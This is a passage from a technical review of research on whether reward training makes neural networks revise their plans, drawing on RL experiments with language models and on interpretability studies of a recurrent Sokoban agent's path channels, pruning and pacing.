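Experiments on latent reasoning, in which a language model does some of its intermediate work in hidden states instead of text, do not favour the simple version of the hypothesis. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) notes that latent steps emit no tokens, so they have no probabilities for GRPO to adjust and no policy-gradient term of their own. Gradients from later tokens may still reach these steps, but *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that the main obstacle to exploration is that the steps are deterministic, so the model computes the same hidden step every time. Adding random noise to the steps helped in some settings. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) reports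 that reinforcement learning alone does not induce latent reasoning in models trained to reason in text, and that developers have to teach it first, usually by fine-tuning.

These models had all learned to reason in words beforehand, so they differ a good deal from a recurrent network trained on a puzzle from the start. A fairer test would be to train one network design from random weights on the same puzzles, once with extra hidden passes and once with a sampled scratchpad, and compare how soon each version began to revise.

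### Which problems the system trains on

Reward can reinforce revision only if some attempts succeed, wherever the revision happens. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph and asked for the path from the centre to a named tip. The model never sampled a correct path when the graph had ten branches of ten nodes each.

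Four training methods stayed at zero. One was Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Two others scored individual steps by whether the model did better continuing from after the step than from before it, but there is no difference when every continuation fails. The fourth rewarded getting at least one of several answers right. But all four worked on a graph with three branches of three nodes, where the model started at about 20%.

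Prakash and Buvanesh also tried scoring the steps with stronger models, which could solve 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. About half the steps or more then received a non-zero score, but the model being trained still failed and often began repeating characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the stronger models were too different from the model being trained for their scores to be useful.

Ordinary Dr. GRPO learned to solve the hard graphs when the training mix included an equal number of easier graphs with five branches and five nodes. Very easy graphs did not help. When the extra graphs had two branches, the model often explored only two branches of the hard graphs before answering. When they had five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list and showed no sign of backtracking on the hard graphs. Mixing all the sizes together also worked, so the developer does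 not have to guess the right difficulty. Prakash and Buvanesh argue that medium-sized graphs teach reusable skills, such as following a branch to its tip and then backtracking. They did not test this explanation separately, and they used a single small model, but the result suggests a way around the problem of rarity, in which a model learns to backtrack on problems it sometimes solves and then uses that skill on problems it has never solved.

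*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a simpler task. The model sees the shuffled links of two separate chains, each with $n$ points, and a starting point on one of them. It outputs points until it reaches the end of either chain, and earns a reward of 1 if that chain contains the starting point. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the task for every $n$ in a single step, but one that writes intermediate points can. The task therefore requires extra computation, whereas Hanna and Corrado's best policy could always act at once.

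The theorem assumes that a share $c$ of the training problems are easy, meaning that they start within some constant distance of the end of a chain. After a training time of order $n^2/(c\varepsilon^2)$, every step the model takes is then a correct step forward with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, even on problems that start further back than any in training. The proof also assumes that the remaining problems are all hard, but experiments succeeded without that assumption. If instead every training problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour stays within $\varepsilon$ of where it began until a time of $\varepsilon^2 e^{\kappa n}$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant, so the wait grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

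This failure has a different cause from the one in the star graphs. An untrained model that wanders between two long chains finishes at the correct end about half the time, so it gets plenty of reward. But a slightly better choice at one step has almost no effect on where a long walk ends. This makes $D$ tiny in the formula $p(1-p)D$, and drawing more samples of the move would not enlarge it.

Ran-Milo and colleagues proved this for a one-layer transformer with a simplified attention mechanism and exact gradients. The proof also assumes that the model starts out more likely to step forward than backward by a definite margin, so even in this setting reward amplifies an existing tendency.

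Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained two larger models to solve systems of arithmetic equations, rewarding the final answer and its format. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 52.9% of the hardest problems after training only on problems of that difficulty, and 96.2% after training on a mixture of all difficulties. A mixture that left out the hardest third still gave 91.6%. A second model, pretrained on worked examples of simpler problems, scored 43%, 85% and 79% in similar comparisons. The researchers describe training on hard problems alone as a complete failure to generalise. That seems too strong for a model that solves about half of them, but including easier problems in training did improve accuracy substantially.

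What a model learns from reward may also be tied to the problems it trained on. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, trained a model to find inputs that would make a short program produce a given output. On unseen programs of the familiar kind, it worked backwards from the output in 85% of its responses and was right about 90% of the time. On three harder sets of problems, it worked backwards in less than 50% of its responses and often guessed whole inputs one after another until it ran out of tokens. This guessing resembles persistent revision, but accuracy on the most unfamiliar set was only 6%.

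Ran-Milo and colleagues' chain task can also be solved with frequent backtracking. They show that a model can earn nearly full reward while stepping backward most of the time, as long as it stays on the right chain until it happens to reach the end. When the model was trained on easy problems, the reward instead produced step-by-step reasoning with almost no revision, and backward steps and switches between chains became less likely. Each correct step can be read directly from the list of links, so a model that reads the list reliably has no early mistakes to undo.

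## How a recurrent Sokoban agent revises a plan

A Sokoban player can make many early mistakes, and the worst are permanent. A standard level has an 8-by-8 area of floor and walls with four boxes and four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, and walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. To push a box left, the player has to stand on its right. A box in a corner therefore stays there, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. Pushing a box onto a target at the mouth of a corridor may also make the level unsolvable by sealing off another box further in, even though the agent earns a reward for the push.

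General Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the board. A bad plan does little harm until the agent makes a push that leaves the puzzle unsolvable, after which a better plan can't help.

### The network

The most closely studied agent is the DRC(3,3). The first 3 is the number of layers, and the second is the number of ticks, or passes through those layers, before each move. The network therefore performs nine layers of computation in sequence per move. The last layer's output feeds back into the first layer at the next tick.

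Each layer is a ConvLSTM, a recurrent layer whose memory has the same layout as the board. It has 32 channels, each with one number per square. The layer updates a square by applying a kernel, a 3-by-3 grid of weights, to the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours. The weights are the same everywhere on the board, so anything the network learns about pushing a box in one place also applies elsewhere. Information mostly travels one square at a time, although a shortcut passes board-wide averages and maximums to every square.

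In simplified notation, a layer updates its memory $c$ and its output $h$ by

$$c \leftarrow f \odot c + i \odot j, \qquad h = o \odot \tanh(c)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the numbers square by square. The network computes the four gates $f$, $i$, $j$ and $o$ by applying kernels to the board and to earlier outputs. In most networks of this kind the output gate $o$ lies between 0 and 1. In the DRC it lies between $-1$ and 1, so it can turn a positive signal negative. The agent's way of dropping bad routes depends on such negative signals.

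The copy that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024 has 1,285,125 parameters. They trained it from random weights on reward alone for two billion steps. Bush and colleagues trained their own copy for 250 million steps, with a penalty of 0.01 per step instead of 0.1. The two groups' findings therefore come from separately trained networks of the same design.

### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues guessed that a network with a board-shaped memory would store its plan as a map. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never, and the correct ones came from what the agent did in the rest of the episode. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square and had 160 weights, so it had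 little capacity to compute a plan itself.

Slightly larger probes, which read a 3-by-3 patch of the hidden state, predicted each direction of box movement with an F1 score of 0.92 to 0.94. (F1 combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) Probes that read the same patch of the board itself scored only about 0.4. The researchers also tested whether the network kept a list of moves, such as "left in three steps' time". Probes for these moves, despite having 10,240 weights, did only a little better than probes that read the board, so the map describes what the network stores much better than a list of moves does.

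The decoded answers, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes can change. In one hand-made level, the probe at first shows a box going down through a corridor to the nearest target. This is the shortest route, but once the box was in the corridor, the agent could not get around it to push it sideways or to reach another box and target. Within two moves, the arrows show a longer route that avoids the corridor. In another level, two boxes initially have routes to the same target. One of the boxes can reach only that target, and within a few ticks the other box's route leads elsewhere.

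Bush and colleagues also added a wall in the middle of some episodes, blocking a route the agent had already planned. The arrows then moved to a new route. This shows flexibility, but not self-correction in the narrow sense, because the original plan was right when the agent made it and the agent changed it in response to new information. When the researchers instead removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent sometimes took it and sometimes kept to the old one. They suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops looking for alternatives.

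All these examples are pictures the researchers selected from hand-made levels. They show that such revisions happen, but not how common they are or how often they go wrong.

### Changing the plan changes the moves

A probe can find information that a network holds but never uses. To check for this, Bush and colleagues edited the hidden state and watched what the agent did. For each possible answer $k$, the trained probe has a vector of weights $w_k$. Adding that vector to the activations $g$ at a square,

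$$g' = g + w_k$$

pushes the network towards representing that answer there.

The researchers used 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

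| Layer edited | Agent takes the long path | Same edit, random probe | Box takes the long route | Same edit, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits to the agent's path worked surprisingly often, presumably because almost any disturbance along the short path can make the agent leave it. Their success varied greatly between random probes. The trained probes did far better, and at layer 3 they succeeded nearly twenty times as often on box routes.

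These levels were designed to have exactly two options, which makes steering easier. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard difficult levels, with a more precise way of editing the activations. Editing a box's planned direction changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases on average. The rate was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box. Editing the agent's own planned direction worked only 7.1% of the time on average, or 20.7% when success with any alternative counted. So the plan for the boxes matters most, and the agent's walking route largely follows from it.

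The edits sometimes failed to control the agent. They seemed to have little effect when they would have pushed a box into an obvious trap. When the researchers steered the agent into a poor plan and then stopped, it usually formed a better plan and followed that. In one nearly empty level, they dictated the first four steps, and on the fifth the agent abandoned the imposed route for a simpler one. The agent may have been correcting a planted error, or it may just have returned to its original plan. The edits changed only the square that the agent or box was on, so the rest of the hidden state may still have held that plan.

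### Where the network keeps its routes

Probes showed that the network has a plan, but not how it builds or discards one. To learn how, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*) inspected all 96 channels of the 2024 network. They found that many could be read without a probe. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right.

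They call these path channels, and counted 59 of them:

- 20 carry the future movements of boxes.
- 10 carry the future movements of the agent.
- 29 combine several directions.

Of the other 37 channels, eight pick out the agent's next action, eight mark objects such as targets, and 21 have no clear interpretation. Short-term path channels mainly cover the next ten or so moves, while long-term ones cover moves from about ten to 50 steps ahead. This helps when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over, and only then does the matching short-term channel become active.

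To test whether these channels carry the plan from one move to the next, the researchers set a channel's previous value to zero at each step and let the network recompute the channel from the latest information. The channel could still take part in the current calculation but could not store anything for later.

| Channels whose memory was erased | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
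| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

Erasing 59 channels would probably do more damage than erasing 37 whatever they contained, so the middle row allows a comparison with equal numbers. In that comparison, the path channels still mattered about four times as much. However, the experiment removes the agent's memory of good plans as well as its ability to revise bad ones, so the 57.6% does not measure what revision contributes.

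Editing path channels directly also changed the agent's moves more reliably than editing through the earlier probes. Edits to box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the box probe, and edits to agent channels succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the agent probe. The researchers attribute the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

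### How a route grows and how it dies

The network starts with short pieces of route. Kernels that read the board activate a few squares next to each box and each target. Plan extension kernels then lengthen these pieces. If a box-right channel is active on one square, these kernels activate the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. They therefore contain a small part of the rules of the game, though nobody gave the network a model of them. A second set of weights extends a route backwards from a target to the squares a box could have come from.

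The network mostly extends a route in a straight line. Separate turning kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, but they are weaker, so the route tends to turn only when it cannot continue straight. At walls, targets and squares next to boxes, negative contributions from other signals stop the route from extending past them.

The same kernels can also remove a route. A kernel multiplies whatever number it finds and passes on the result, so it carries a negative number along the route just as it carries a positive one. For a single row of squares and a single direction, a stripped-down version of the update is

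$$R_{\text{new}}(x) = w_f\,R(x-1) + w_b\,R(x+1)$$

where $R(x)$ is the box-right activation on square $x$, $w_f$ is the weight that extends routes forwards and $w_b$ the weight that extends them backwards. The real network adds signals from the board and from other channels, and squashes the result.

Suppose both weights are 0.5 and a route runs through squares A, B and C, each with an activation of 1. The square before A stays at 1. The square after C turns out to be a wall, and its activation is held at $-1$. The numbers are invented, but they show how a dead end weakens the route behind it:

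| | A | B | C | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| After one update | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| After two | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| After three | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −1 |

A negative signal spreads from the obstacle along the route, one square at a time. If the obstacle is at the far end of the route, the backward weights carry the signal towards the beginning. If it is at the beginning, the forward weights carry the signal towards the end. Taufeeque and colleagues call this process pruning.

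The network also has to choose between possible routes. Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, and each reinforces itself, so soon only the strongest direction stays active, a mechanism known as winner-takes-all. The researchers tested it on a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. Both routes were visible in the channels at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other over the next two steps. When the researchers removed the kernels that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active. Long-term channels are not part of this mechanism, so plans for later can persist.

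### One board, step by step

Taufeeque and colleagues show all these parts working together on a 20-by-20 board, four times the area of the boards the agent trained on. The level is simple for a person and has an obvious dead end. The route forks at square D1, and one branch bends at D2 and ends at a wall at D3.

1. The network starts one piece of route at the box and another at the target. The first grows forwards and the second grows backwards.
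2. The backward piece reaches D1. It could continue straight up the board, which would mean that the box comes down through those squares, or it could turn left, which would mean that the box arrives from the left. The straight option gets much more activation because the straight-line kernels are stronger. Winner-takes-all suppresses the turn.
3. The route continues up to D2, where it meets a wall and has to turn. It then runs on through the box-right channel until it hits another wall at D3.
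4. The output gate becomes strongly negative at D3. The forward extension kernel carries the negative activation back from D3 towards D2, along the route that the network has just built.
5. As the failed route weakens, so does the box-down activation at D1. It no longer suppresses the alternative there, and the box-right activation takes over.
6. The route grows again from D1 in the new direction and joins the piece coming from the box. The agent now has a complete and correct plan.

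In the slides for the researchers' conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the collision at D3 is visible at step 5 and the correct route is in place by step 9. The agent undoes the wrong branch and completes the right one within those four moves, or 12 ticks.

This is backtracking in the strict sense, since the network goes back to its choice at D1 but keeps the piece of route between the target and D1 and the piece growing from the box.

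To test whether the negative activation caused the backtracking, the researchers reversed its sign at the wall squares near D3. The backtracking stopped, and the network produced a route through the wall. They looked for similar events in 512 levels, choosing moments when a planned square's activation fell by more than half in one step just after a neighbouring square had gone negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The lower figure is unsurprising because short-term channels also go negative when a rival route wins and when other learned rules steer the agent away from trapping a box. But the researchers selected these moments because they already looked like pruning, so the percentages don't measure the share of all the agent's revisions that happen this way.

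The mechanism also has a limited range because activation fades as a route gets longer. As a result, the unmodified agent fails on 30-by-30 and 40-by-40 versions of the same level. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let it solve the level at sizes up to 40 by 40. With a factor of 1.4, however, the plan could get stuck in a loop, with the network unable to backtrack. Stronger kernels make plans more stable, including wrong ones. To self-correct, an agent has to keep a plan long enough to complete it but still be able to abandon it, and here both abilities depend on the same weights.

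A single trained network might have found an unusual solution, so the researchers examined four more, each trained from a different random start. An automatic labelling method found similar sets of path channels in all four, with 21 to 28 for box movements and six to eight for the agent's. All four also had forward and backward extension kernels and the winner-takes-all pattern, though the pattern was less clear in some networks. This is good evidence that training reliably produces these components. The researchers did not repeat the sign-reversal test on the four networks, so there is only indirect evidence that they prune routes in the same way.

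### Is it search?

The researchers agree that the agent forms plans and acts on them, but they have described the process differently. Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search requires an agent to compare the predicted outcomes of alternative plans, and in 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that this agent does not.

The researchers had two main reasons, and one was that they could not find a value attached to each plan. A probe with access to the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variation in the network's overall estimate of its future reward. But a probe given only the average activation of each channel did nearly as well, probably by counting the squares the agent still had to cross, which is almost enough to work out the reward. Probes on individual squares were less accurate, and the researchers found no sign in them of separate values for separate plans.

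Their other reason came from a comparison with A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising positions first. If the DRC searched like A*, it should have needed more thinking steps on levels where A* examined more positions, but the relationship was weak. This suggests the DRC doesn't search like A*, though the researchers acknowledge that it could be searching with different rules of thumb.

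Bush and colleagues think the agent has learned a search that runs forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, on several routes at once. By their definition, a planning agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences and act on them, but it need not finish several plans and rank them. They therefore count dropping a route because it would block a corridor as evaluation. Their evidence that the agent does this was mostly visual, and a sequence of arrows can look like evaluation even if some other process produced it.

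In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues describe the missing process as bidirectional search, which brings them closer to the opposing view. Targets produce positive activation and obstacles produce negative activation. Both spread along routes, and the agent follows the stronger route. The paper compares these path-channel activations to a value function, which estimates how much reward to expect. The comparison is more cautious in the slides, which use the phrase "sort of a value function".

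The activations don't measure how much reward a route would earn. The agent loses 0.1 reward with every step, so a box route of 13 squares should be worth at least 0.6 less than one of seven, before discounting. But when the researchers gave the network a hidden state containing two such routes, each two squares short of the target, it chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. The network chooses whichever route connects first, and if both connect at the same time, it chooses the one with the stronger activation. It normally chooses short routes because they have fewer squares to cover and so connect first, which means it never needs to compare their lengths.

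Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what counts as evaluating a plan. The 2024 definition allows competing plans to be incomplete. In the level with two equal routes, two such plans are active at the same time and the network selects one, so that part of the definition now seems to be met. But there is still no comparison of predicted outcomes. The network tests whether a route is possible and lets the possible ones compete, which is closer to search than the 2024 paper acknowledged but is not a search for the most rewarding plan.

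### Does the agent correct itself?

The agent's commitment to an early plan is clearest in levels that Bush and colleagues built around a corridor. One box stands beside a target at the entrance, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target blocks the corridor and loses the level. In the levels with the longest corridors, the probe initially shows the agent planning that push, and the agent makes it if the researchers let it act at once. The dead end on the 20-by-20 board is weaker evidence of commitment, because the route to D3 never reached the box and the agent may not have been ready to act on it.

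Both cases meet the **reversal** criterion. In the corridor levels, if the agent gets a few thinking steps first, the arrow at the entrance changes and the agent pushes the box out of the way instead. On the other board, the favoured direction at D1 changes.

**Error.** The Sokoban evidence is strongest here. Reversing the sign of the activation at D3 stopped the revision, so the network gave up the route because of the wall. The wall had been on the board from the start, so the agent revised its route without new information. In the corridor levels, the plan changes when a path that the network is extending backwards from the far box reaches the entrance. Bush and colleagues also took 200 similar levels that the agent normally lost and added the vector for stepping into the corridor at its entrance. With a suitable strength and layer, this let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have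 lost.

The steering experiments show that the agent acts on the plan in its hidden state. A revision that changes this plan before the agent reaches the relevant square should therefore change its moves too, and in the corridor levels it does.

In the corridor levels, the agent has to revise its plan to win. How much revision helps in ordinary play is less clear, because some revisions are useless or harmful. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level with two equally good paths in which the agent took three steps to the right, then walked back and went left, and each wasted step reduced its reward. In another level, it kept trying indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target, the kind of conflict it resolved in Bush and colleagues' examples.

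To measure the benefit properly, researchers would have to compare the agent's first complete plan with its last over many ordinary levels and calculate the fix and break rates. They could also disable pruning throughout each level and count how many fewer levels the agent solved. Neither group has published such a count. The agent solves more levels when it has extra time to think, which suggests its revisions help on balance, but some of that gain must come from completing unfinished plans rather than replacing wrong ones.

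## When plan revision appears in training, and in which networks

A Sokoban agent isn't pretrained on text, so its ability to revise a plan has to come from its training on the game. Reward may be responsible, or a network of the same design might learn to revise under any training that made it good at the game. Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC in 2019 and wanted to build in as little structure as possible. Other researchers had copied the structure of a search tree or a simulator into their networks, but Guez and colleagues used standard parts (convolutional layers and recurrent memory) and let the network learn how to use them. Their design still suits the puzzle, because its memory has the same layout as the board.

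### One puzzle, seven kinds of network

Guez and colleagues trained the DRC and six other kinds of network on Sokoban by reward, then tested them on unseen levels.

| Network | What the design provides | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Board-shaped memory, three passes per move | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Many layers, no memory | 14% | 96% |
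| Plain convolutional network | Fewer layers, no memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | A learned model of the game for simulating moves | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3) | Memory without the board's layout, three passes per move | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Layers arranged as a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | A planning routine for grids | 12% | 56% |

The networks with planning machinery did worse than the plain convolutional one, so training on reward can produce a good player without such machinery. But a high solve rate is weak evidence of plan revision, because the ResNet, which has no memory between moves, came within three points of the DRC.

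Guez and colleagues' method for making harder levels helps explain this. They trained a small DRC and wiped its memory at every step. It still solved about 95% of ordinary levels, and a new level entered the "medium" set only if this agent failed it ten times. An agent can therefore solve most ordinary levels without carrying a plan from one move to the next and correcting it along the way. The agents in the later studies trained on ordinary levels, so only a small share of their training rewarded them for carrying a plan over.

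The easy levels may still have been useful. Networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their training levels than networks trained on 900,000 did. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large collection contains a natural progression from easy to hard, while a network with few levels may never succeed on the harder ones. Prakash and Buvanesh later similarly found that their language model learned hard graphs only after they added easier ones to the training data.

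### What extra time is worth

Thinking steps test more directly whether an agent can improve on its first plan. Guez and colleagues gave five trained DRCs up to ten of these steps at the start of 5,000 medium levels, and the networks solved about 5% more of them. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found a gain of 4.7% from six steps, but performance declined slightly beyond 16.

Most of the gain seems to come from avoiding hasty pushes. On the levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early without them. The effect is stronger in the corridor levels that Bush and colleagues designed, where the obvious first push loses the game. Their agent solved none of the 200 levels when it moved at once, but the vast majority when it had time to think first. But in one level that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, the agent took a less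 efficient route after thinking than without it.

The fully connected LSTM got no such benefit from extra time, even though it had memory and learned from the same reward on the same puzzle. It is a counterexample to the simplest version of the generality claim, but not a decisive one. The LSTM was a much weaker player, so it may have formed plans too poor for extra time to improve, and Guez and colleagues did not probe it for plans. Still, reward and recurrence together were not enough to produce a measurable gain from extra time.

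### The first 70 million steps

Taufeeque and colleagues measured how much extra thinking steps helped the agent during a training run of two billion steps. At each point, they subtracted the share of levels it solved with no thinking steps from the share it solved with eight. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps, or 3.5% of the run, and it grew somewhat further until about 200 million. After that, it persisted on hard levels and slowly faded on medium ones.

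The agent may have kept revising its plans despite the fading. Its success rate on medium levels without extra thinking steps rose from 47.9% at 100 million training steps to 76.6% at the end, which left fewer levels that thinking steps could help it solve. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that it also became better at taking time when it needed it. The agent in Hanna and Corrado's corridor eventually learned from reward to stop thinking, but hard Sokoban levels seem too varied for an agent to learn to do without it.

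To look more closely at the early period, Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps, and trained new probes on each copy. They also gave each copy five thinking steps on 1,000 medium levels and counted how many more levels it solved than without them. Copies whose plans the probes could read more accurately also gained more from thinking, and the correlation was strong in all three layers.

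A second measure comes closer to measuring revision. Bush and colleagues compared the accuracy of the network's plan at the first and last of the 15 ticks that make up five thinking steps. The network's ability to improve its plan over those ticks emerged early in training, in the same period as its ability to solve more levels with extra time.

These curves show that the agent acquired the ability early in training. They are much weaker evidence that better plans caused the benefit, because nearly everything about an agent improves in its first 50 million steps. The probe scores may also have risen partly because the agent's behaviour became steadier, rather than because its planning improved. Probes are scored on how well they predict what the agent goes on to do, and an agent that wanders is hard to predict from any information. One way to reduce both problems would be to train many agents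 for the same number of steps and check whether those with clearer plans gain more from thinking.

Neither group counted how often the agent replaced a wrong plan at each stage of training, so the curves show only when it began to improve its plans in any way, including by revising them.

### Walking in circles

The most direct evidence about incentives comes from a behavior that Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing. The agent they trained, which could not stand still, sometimes walked in a circle and returned to its starting square without touching a box. This looks like a waste of reward, because every step carried a penalty of 0.1, ten times the penalty in the other two studies. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of them starting within the first five steps of a level.

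A rough calculation shows how much pacing must raise an agent's chance of solving a level to make up for the delay. It assumes a level that needs 30 steps, the median for the training levels, and leaves out the rewards for individual boxes. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.97, the discounted return at the start is about 2.1 for solving the level directly, about 1.8 for solving it after a two-step detour, and about −3.2 for failing, because the penalties continue until the time limit. If an agent would otherwise succeed 70% of the time, a two-step detour must raise its chances to about 74.5% to give the same expected return. A six-step detour must raise them to about 84%.

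Six thinking steps raised success by only 4.7% on average, so an agent that paced for six steps on every level would lose reward. Pacing increases reward only if the agent does it mainly on levels where its plan is poor. Consistent with this, the box plan on hard levels had an F1 score of 51% when a cycle began, compared with 68% at the same point in other episodes.

Plans also improved faster during cycles. Their F1 score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 outside cycles, and they grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Taufeeque and colleagues matched the two groups by time step but not by plan quality, and a poor plan has more room to improve. The gains are also small next to the initial gap, since a four-step cycle would add about four points. The growth in length suggests that the agent spent much of the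 time completing routes rather than replacing them.

Two substitution experiments give better evidence that the agent uses the time and not the walk itself:

- Six thinking steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75% of the early cycles.
- When the agent was about to walk in a circle, the researchers made it stand still for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more.

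Taufeeque and colleagues then trained new copies of the network for 800 million steps with an extra move that did nothing. Ordinary moves still carried a penalty of 0.1, while the penalty for waiting was set to 0.1, 0.09, 0.07 or 0.05. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more the agents waited. The total number of steps they spent waiting or circling decreased only slightly, so waiting mostly replaced circling. The share of medium levels they solved fell from 70% to 60%. The researchers describe the performance as similar, but a ten-point drop suggests that the change affected more than how the agents passed the time.

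This experiment shows that reward affects how an agent gets time to compute. It doesn't show that reward produced the revisions the agent makes in that time, because a good plan was worth the same in every version. Researchers could test whether it did by making mistakes easier to undo, for example by letting the player pull boxes as well as push them. If reward pressure sustains revision before the first push, agents trained under the easier rules should revise less before that push.

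Taufeeque and colleagues call most of the pacing deliberate, which is probably too strong if it implies that the agent stores a decision to stall. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle had an F1 of only 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. A simpler account is that training favoured harmless moves while the plan was unfinished. Some cycles have no use, since an agent that has made a level unsolvable often walks in circles until time runs out.

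### Without repeated passes, and without memory

Comparing DRCs with different numbers of layers and passes can show whether their ability to revise plans comes from the repeated passes.

The DRC(1,1) has one layer and makes one pass per move. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it also forms plans and improves them during thinking steps. They found that it walks in circles too, and that about 60% of these circles disappear when it gets extra time. Its plans are reliable only for the near future, and it solves fewer levels.

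To separate the effect of layers from that of passes, Bush and colleagues trained one agent with a single layer that runs nine times per move and another with nine layers that each run once, for 100 million steps each. The agent with nine passes solved 84.9% of unseen levels, and thinking steps let it solve only 0.8% more of the medium levels. The agent with nine layers solved 94.2% and gained 5.3%. Repeating a layer within a move is therefore neither necessary for the benefit nor enough to produce much of it. The comparison is not quite even, because nine separate layers have many more weights than one layer used nine times. The nine-layer agent also still has memory from move to move, and it took more moves to arrive at its plans.

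A ResNet has no such memory between moves. It chooses each move by passing the board through a fixed stack of layers. Bush and colleagues trained one with 24 blocks of layers for 250 million steps and found plans in it that became more accurate from layer to layer. Plans for the boxes improved until about the tenth block, and plans for the agent's own path until about the sixteenth. In one level, the plan in the first layer routes two boxes to the same target, and later layers reroute one of them. The DRC resolves the same kind of conflict over several ticks.

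This is some evidence that reward can produce revision in a network that never repeats a computation. But it comes from four illustrated levels, and in two of them the plan was still wrong at the tenth block. Each layer also had its own probe, and the early probes were less accurate, so some apparent changes of plan could be probe errors. Editing the plan did change the agent's moves, and worked very well in the first layer, which suggests that even the early plan affects what the agent does.

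Taufeeque and colleagues examined a smaller ResNet with nine blocks. Probes that read all its layers together predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. The plan formed in the early and middle layers and did not improve as the agent moved, because the network recomputed it each time. The number of layers limits how many times a ResNet can revise its plan, and thinking steps do not help it.

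Training with reward has therefore produced plans in networks with and without memory, and with and without repeated passes. All of these networks use convolutional layers, which let a network apply the same rule for extending a route at every square. Among the Sokoban networks with memory in these studies, only the LSTM had a memory that was not arranged like the board, and only the LSTM did not benefit from extra time.

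### Other games

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. The path probes they had used in Sokoban found little. Probes limited to the next 16 steps did better, although the researchers could not tell whether the network represented the direction of the agent's path or only the squares on it. The decoded paths often led to a power pill or an edible ghost, and the agent seemed to change large parts of them as it moved. Those changes are poor evidence of self-correction because the ghosts keep moving, which can make a previously sensible path a bad one. The results are also preliminary and come only from probes, without edits to the hidden state.

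ForageWorld is a less tidy test. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a general-purpose recurrent memory of 512 units to find food and water and avoid predators. The map was 96 by 96 squares, but an agent could see only a 9-by-11 window of it. The agents explored widely at first and later returned to places where they had found food. A simple decoder could predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from the agent's hidden state.

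Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe this as planning-like behaviour that emerges in model-free agents. However, the agents were trained to predict their own current position as well as to earn reward. When the researchers removed the prediction target, the decoder did no better than chance and the agents performed worse in large arenas, so reward alone did not produce the representation. The prediction of future positions could also reflect regular habits instead of a plan, and the study did not test whether agents drop bad plans.

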